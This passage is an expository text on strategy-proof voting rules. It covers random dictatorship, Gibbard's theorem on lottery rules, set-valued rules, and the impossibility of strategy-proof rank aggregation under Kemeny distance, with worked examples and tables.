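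| Supporters of a | Chance that a wins under majority with a coin | Chance that a wins under random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 75% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

With four voters, majority with a coin draws a quota of 2 or 3, and random dictatorship draws a quota of 1, 2, 3 or 4, in each case with equal probability. Neutrality leaves only p(3) and p(4) to choose, with 1/2 ≤ p(3) ≤ p(4) ≤ 1. Every neutral rule is therefore a mixture of three rules: majority with a coin, a coin toss unless the voters are unanimous, and a coin toss always. Random dictatorship mixes the first two equally. The three rules are the neutral rules with ties from the discussion of May's theorem, except that a coin now settles the ties.

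If all four votes are random, each voter gets their way 68.8% of the time under majority with a coin and 62.5% under random dictatorship. But random dictatorship is better for a permanent minority. When the same five of nine voters always outvote the other four, it gives the four their way four ninths of the time, and the average voter's chance falls only from 55.6% under majority to 50.6%. That loss seems acceptable over many small decisions. Random dictatorship is harder to accept for one large decision, because a proposal that eight of nine people support would fail one time in nine.

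### Three or more alternatives

With three or more alternatives, a ranking no longer determines how a voter compares lotteries. Someone who ranks abc might prefer b for certain to an equal chance of all three, or the reverse. Gibbard assumes that voters maximize expected utility, and calls a lottery rule strategy-proof only if no voter can gain by misreporting their ranking, whatever utilities fit that ranking. So for every alternative x, an honest ballot must give the voter the highest available chance of a winner they rank at least as high as x.

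By Gibbard's 1977 theorem, every such rule is a random mixture of rules that each use only one voter's ballot or let only two alternatives win. Random dictatorship mixes rules of the first kind, and a majority vote between two randomly drawn alternatives mixes rules of the second. Nobody can gain by lying in that vote, because a false ballot can change the result only in favor of the alternative the voter likes less.

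Two-outcome rules return as building blocks because, when a voter swaps two neighbouring alternatives x and y on their ballot, a strategy-proof rule can change only the probabilities of x and y. Suppose the swap leaves the same three alternatives at the top. The total probability of those three can't change, because otherwise a voter who valued them far above the rest could gain by submitting whichever ballot gave the higher total. The same is true of every other top group that the swap preserves, so the probability of each alternative other than x and y must stay the same.

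Suppose voter 2 swaps some other pair. At least one of x and y is not in that pair, so voter 2's swap doesn't affect its probability, whether it comes before or after voter 1's swap. The amount of probability that voter 1 moves between x and y therefore stays the same. That amount can depend only on voter 1's own ballot and on how the others rank x against y. Gibbard shows that it is the sum of two parts, one for each of these. The first part behaves like a rule that one voter controls, and the second like a vote between x and y alone.

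If the rule must also be efficient, only random dictatorships remain, though they may give voters unequal chances of deciding the outcome. The mixture can't include a two-outcome rule for x and y, because one of those two could then win when everyone ranks a third alternative above both. It also can't include a one-voter rule that sometimes elects y when its voter ranks x above y, because y could then win when all the other voters also rank x above y. Each remaining rule in the mixture always elects a particular voter's favourite. If the rule must also be anonymous, every voter is equally likely to decide.

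Random dictatorship can still give a result that everyone likes less than a compromise. Suppose two voters rank abc and cba, and each values their favourite at 1, b at 0.9 and their last choice at 0. Drawing a ballot gives each an expected utility of 0.5, while electing b would give both 0.9. Gibbard proves that a strategy-proof rule for three or more alternatives must have an ordinary dictator if it never chooses a lottery when another would be better for everyone.

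Gibbard considers strategy-proof mixtures "grossly defective" for making community decisions. This seems too harsh for random dictatorship, which never elects an alternative that everyone ranks below another and gives every group influence in proportion to its size. But it ignores how voters rank the alternatives below their first choice. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extends the theorem from ranked ballots to other kinds of ballot.

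### Anonymous and neutral lotteries

Barberà (1979), in *Majority and positional voting in a probabilistic framework*, described the strategy-proof lottery rules that are both anonymous and neutral. Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022), in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, state the theorem in terms of two families. Every such rule is a mixture of one rule from each:

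- A point voting rule draws a ballot at random and then a position on it, where higher positions are at least as likely as lower ones. The alternative in that position wins.
- A supporting size rule draws two alternatives at random, and then uses an anonymous, neutral and strategy-proof lottery to choose between them.

Under a supporting size rule, the probability that x wins is

2/(m(m − 1)) × the sum of p(n_xy) over all other alternatives y

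where n_xy is the number of voters who rank x above y. The function p never falls and satisfies p(k) + p(n − k) = 1, as it did for two alternatives. When m = 2, the formula reduces to p(k) itself.

Suppose four of nine voters rank abc, four rank cba and one ranks bac. Majorities of five to four prefer b to each of the others, so b is the Condorcet winner. The table shows the results of three rules.

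| Rule | Procedure | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | Draw a ballot and elect its favourite | 44% | 11% | 44% |
| Randomized Borda | Draw two alternatives and let one random ballot decide | 33% | 37% | 30% |
| Randomized Copeland | Draw two alternatives and let the majority decide | 33% | 67% | 0 |

Randomized Borda belongs to both families, because drawing the pair and then a ballot is equivalent to drawing a position with probability proportional to its Borda points.

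Randomized Copeland does best for b. It gives a Condorcet winner a probability of 2/m, where m is the number of alternatives, so 20% with ten alternatives. Brandt and colleagues prove that no strategy-proof rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner more, even if the rule need not be anonymous or neutral. Randomized Copeland is also inefficient. With ten alternatives, one that every voter ranks below a particular rival may still beat the other eight, which gives it a probability of 17.8%, almost as much as a Condorcet winner gets.

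Allowing a little inefficiency doesn't help much either. Suppose an alternative that everyone ranks below another can win with a probability of at most 1%. With ten alternatives, Brandt and colleagues' result implies that the mixture must still put at least 90% of its weight on a random dictatorship.

### Weaker requirements for lotteries

Under Gibbard's definition, a lie succeeds if it helps the voter under at least one assignment of utilities that fits their ranking. In *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, Brandt and Lederer (2024) count a lie as successful only if it helps under every such assignment. Many more rules are strategyproof under this weaker requirement, including the rule that selects each alternative with probability proportional to the square of the number of voters who rank it first.

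In our seven-voter election, a and b had three first places each and c had one, from a voter who ranks cba. The squares of these counts are 9, 9 and 1. If that voter ranks b first instead, the squares become 9, 16 and 0.

| Last voter's ballot | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| cba (honest) | 47.4% | 47.4% | 5.3% |
| bca (misreport) | 36% | 64% | 0 |

The lie makes the voter's last choice less likely, but it removes any chance of their favourite. If c is worth 1 to the voter, b 0.9 and a 0, the lie raises their expected utility from 0.48 to 0.58. If b is worth only 0.1, the lie lowers it from 0.10 to 0.06. The lie therefore doesn't count as a manipulation in the weak sense.

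Brandt and Lederer prove that any rule with probabilities proportional to suitable scores is weakly strategy-proof. Scores are suitable if moving an alternative up never lowers its score, swapping two neighbours never affects the scores of the others, and any swap that changes the score of the alternative that falls also changes the score of the one that rises. Raising the number of first places to the tenth power instead of squaring it also meets these conditions, and gives c less than one chance in 100,000, so the rule is very close to ordinary plurality. But the voter in the example knows how much they like b. If they like b almost as much as c, they have the same reason to lie as under plurality, so weak strategy-proofness gives them little reason to be honest.

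Brandt and Lederer conjecture that no weakly strategy-proof rule is both efficient and certain to elect a Condorcet winner when there is one. They prove this for rules that choose with equal probability from a set of alternatives, when there are at least five alternatives and the number of voters is odd and at least five. If voters may be indifferent between alternatives, and there are at least four voters and four alternatives, no anonymous and neutral rule is weakly strategy-proof and always returns a lottery that no other lottery improves on for everyone. A computer produced the first proof of this result, which used 47 profiles. Brandt and Lederer give a proof that uses 13 profiles and can be checked by hand.

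Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, studies which utilities ensure that voters can't gain by misreporting their preferences. One rule elects an alternative for certain if all but k voters rank it first, and otherwise draws a ballot at random. Suppose k = 2 and seven of ten voters rank b first, two rank a first, and the last ranks c first, b second and a third. The chances are 70% for b, 20% for a and 10% for c. If the last voter ranks b first instead, b has eight first places and wins for certain. The voter gives up a 10% chance of c to avoid a 20% chance of a, so honesty is best if the utility gap between c and b is at least twice the gap between b and a. In general, the gap between a voter's first and second choices must be at least k times the gap between their second and last choices.

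This condition excludes the voters most likely to manipulate, those who are nearly indifferent between two favourites. Lederer proves that if an efficient rule must also prevent these voters from manipulating, it can hardly be more decisive than random dictatorship. A committee whose members each have one clear favourite could reasonably use Lederer's rule, but one choosing among several strong applicants probably could not.

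### Sets of winners

A rule could also return a set of winners and leave the final choice for later, as a committee does when it draws up a shortlist. Whether a voter gains by lying then depends on how they compare sets, which their ranking of the alternatives doesn't determine.

The omninomination rule returns every alternative that at least one voter ranks first. For example, one voter may rank c first, b second and a last, while the others' favourites are a and c. The rule then returns {a,c} if that voter votes honestly and {a,b,c} if they put b first.

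| How the voter compares sets | Which set is better? |
|---|---|
| By their best members | Neither |
| By their worst members | Neither |
| One set is better only if each of its members beats every member of the other | Neither |
| By an even draw from the set, with b worth more than the average of a and c | {a,b,c} |
| By an even draw from the set, with b worth less than the average of a and c | {a,c} |

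The omninomination rule is strategy-proof for voters who use any of the first three comparisons. An honest ballot always puts the voter's favourite in the set, so an optimist, who looks only at the best member, cannot gain by lying. A pessimist, who looks only at the worst member, can't remove the other voters' favourites. Under the third comparison, Kelly's, no set can be better than one that contains the voter's favourite. But a voter who expects an even draw can gain by adding b to the set as a compromise.

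John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz extended the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to rules of this kind. In its standard form, their theorem assumes a finite number of voters, strict ballots and at least three alternatives, each of which is the only winner at some profile. Under these assumptions, if neither optimists nor pessimists can ever gain by misreporting, there is a voter whose favourite always belongs to the winning set.

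This voter is much less powerful than a dictator, because the set of winners may contain many other alternatives. But an anonymous rule must give every voter the same privilege, so the set has to include every voter's favourite. With nine voters and nine different favourites, the rule returns at least nine winners, and most of the choice still has to be made.

In Barberà, Dutta and Sen (2001), voters rank sets by expected utility, using their own estimates of how likely each member is to be the final choice. A strategy-proof rule must then be dictatorial if it returns a set whenever all voters like that set best. If all voters consider each member equally likely to be chosen, the rule may instead return the favourites of two fixed voters.

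*Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences Under Conditional Expected Utility* (Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan, 2026) studies rules that choose the set of winners at random. If voters may have different estimates of each alternative's chance of being drawn from the set, the result is again a random dictatorship. If they all expect an even draw, the rule chooses one or two voters at random and returns their favourites. The only exception is with exactly three alternatives and at least four voters, where there are also strategy-proof rules that are not mixtures of deterministic rules. Drawing two voters treats everyone equally and keeps the set small, but for most purposes it is only a modest improvement on drawing one.

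### Rankings

A hiring committee may want to rank all applicants in case its first choice declines the job. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* measures how far a result is from a voter's own ranking by the Kemeny distance, the number of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders. A rule is strategy-proof in this sense if no voter can bring the result closer to their true ranking by misreporting.

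Kemeny's rule, which minimizes the total distance from the ballots, fails this test. Suppose five voters' true rankings are abcd, cdab, dbac, bcda and adcb, and they vote accordingly. The rule returns dabc, with a total distance of 13. This ranking orders four of the six pairs differently from the fourth voter's true ranking, bcda. If that voter submits cbda instead, the total for dabc rises to 14, while the total for cdab falls from 14 to 13. The rule then returns cdab, which differs from the voter's true ranking on only three pairs.

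The main theorem in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* is that no anonymous rule that respects unanimity is strategy-proof if there are at least five alternatives and an even number of voters, or four alternatives and a number of voters divisible by four. A rule respects unanimity if the resulting ranking puts x above y whenever every voter does.

Anonymity matters more here than in the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. We can't replace it with the absence of a dictator, because some strategy-proof rules respect unanimity and have no dictator. With three alternatives, no reasonable rule for electing a single winner is strategy-proof, but Kemeny's rule for choosing a ranking is, if it breaks ties suitably.

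The proof starts from two cases that a computer can settle, one with five alternatives and two voters and one with four alternatives and four voters. For each profile and each possible ranking, a true-or-false variable records whether the rule returns that ranking at that profile. One set of constraints requires exactly one ranking per profile. Another excludes any pair of rankings at two profiles that would let a voter gain by moving from one profile to the other.

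With five alternatives and two voters, there are 14,400 profiles, but anonymity reduces them to 7,260 tallies. For most tallies, unanimity rules out many of the 120 possible results. The remaining problem has 227,880 variables and more than 59 million constraints, and a program can show in less than a minute that no assignment satisfies all the constraints. A readable proof of this case takes over 20 pages and applies strategy-proofness more than 3,000 times. The case with four voters involves thousands of profiles, too many for a readable proof. The proof checker Isabelle has verified the whole theorem, including both cases.

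Two arguments extend the result to larger numbers:

- **More alternatives.** Suppose a suitable rule existed for seven alternatives. We could use it for five by adding two more at the bottom of every ballot, in a fixed order, and deleting them from the result. Unanimity keeps them at the bottom, so they never affect a voter's distance from the result. The new rule would therefore be anonymous, unanimous and strategy-proof, which is impossible for two voters.
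- **More voters.** Suppose a suitable rule existed for six voters. We could use it for two by counting each ballot three times. If one of the two voters lied, we could change the three copies one at a time. By strategy-proofness, no step could bring the result closer to the voter's true ranking, so the lie as a whole could not either.

The first argument works for any number of extra alternatives, and the second for any multiple of the original number of voters. Neither extends a result from an even number of voters to an odd number.

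| Alternatives | Voters a multiple of 4 | Other even numbers | Odd numbers from 3 up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | A rule exists | A rule exists | A rule exists |
| 4 | Impossible | Not covered | A rule exists for 3 and 5 voters |
| 5 or more | Impossible | Impossible | Not covered |

The impossibility also holds for odd numbers of voters and at least five alternatives if the rule must put x above y whenever all voters but one do. If such a rule existed for seven voters, fixing one voter's ballot would give a unanimous rule for the other six, which the theorem excludes. This stronger requirement is demanding for three voters but becomes mild as the group grows.

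When majority preferences form a consistent ranking, it seems natural for a rule to return that ranking. Another theorem in the paper, which does not assume anonymity, shows that with four or more alternatives, no strategy-proof rule always does so if the number of voters is odd and at least nine. For exactly four alternatives, a computer proof extends this result to every number of voters from three up. The rules that exist for three and five voters must therefore sometimes overrule a consistent majority ranking. The open cases are unlikely to contain a rule that a committee would want to use.

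The choice of distance is easier to dispute. It gives a disagreement about the two best applicants no more weight than one about the two weakest, although a committee hiring one person cares mostly about the top of the ranking. Putting all the weight on first place doesn't help, because the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies when voters care only about who comes first. Whether some intermediate weighting allows a good strategy-proof rule is an open question.

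Kemeny's rule meets a weaker standard. A ranking is between two others if it keeps every comparison on which they agree. Under Kemeny's rule, no lie can produce a new result that is between the voter's true ranking and the honest result. In the example, both bcda and dabc put b above c, but the lie leads to cdab, which puts c above b. The voter loses that comparison and wins two others. This standard excludes only lies that improve the result without losing the voter any comparison, and many voters would accept such a loss.

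The gains from lying can also be large. With ten alternatives there are 45 pairs, and under Kemeny's rule a voter who agrees with the result on only one pair can sometimes raise this to 35 by lying. Under the Minimal Compromise rule, which orders alternatives by the worst position any voter gives them, lying can multiply a voter's agreements by at most eight, which is still a large gain.

A group can again avoid the impossibility by drawing one voter at random and adopting that voter's ranking. This rule is anonymous, respects unanimity and gives nobody a reason to lie.
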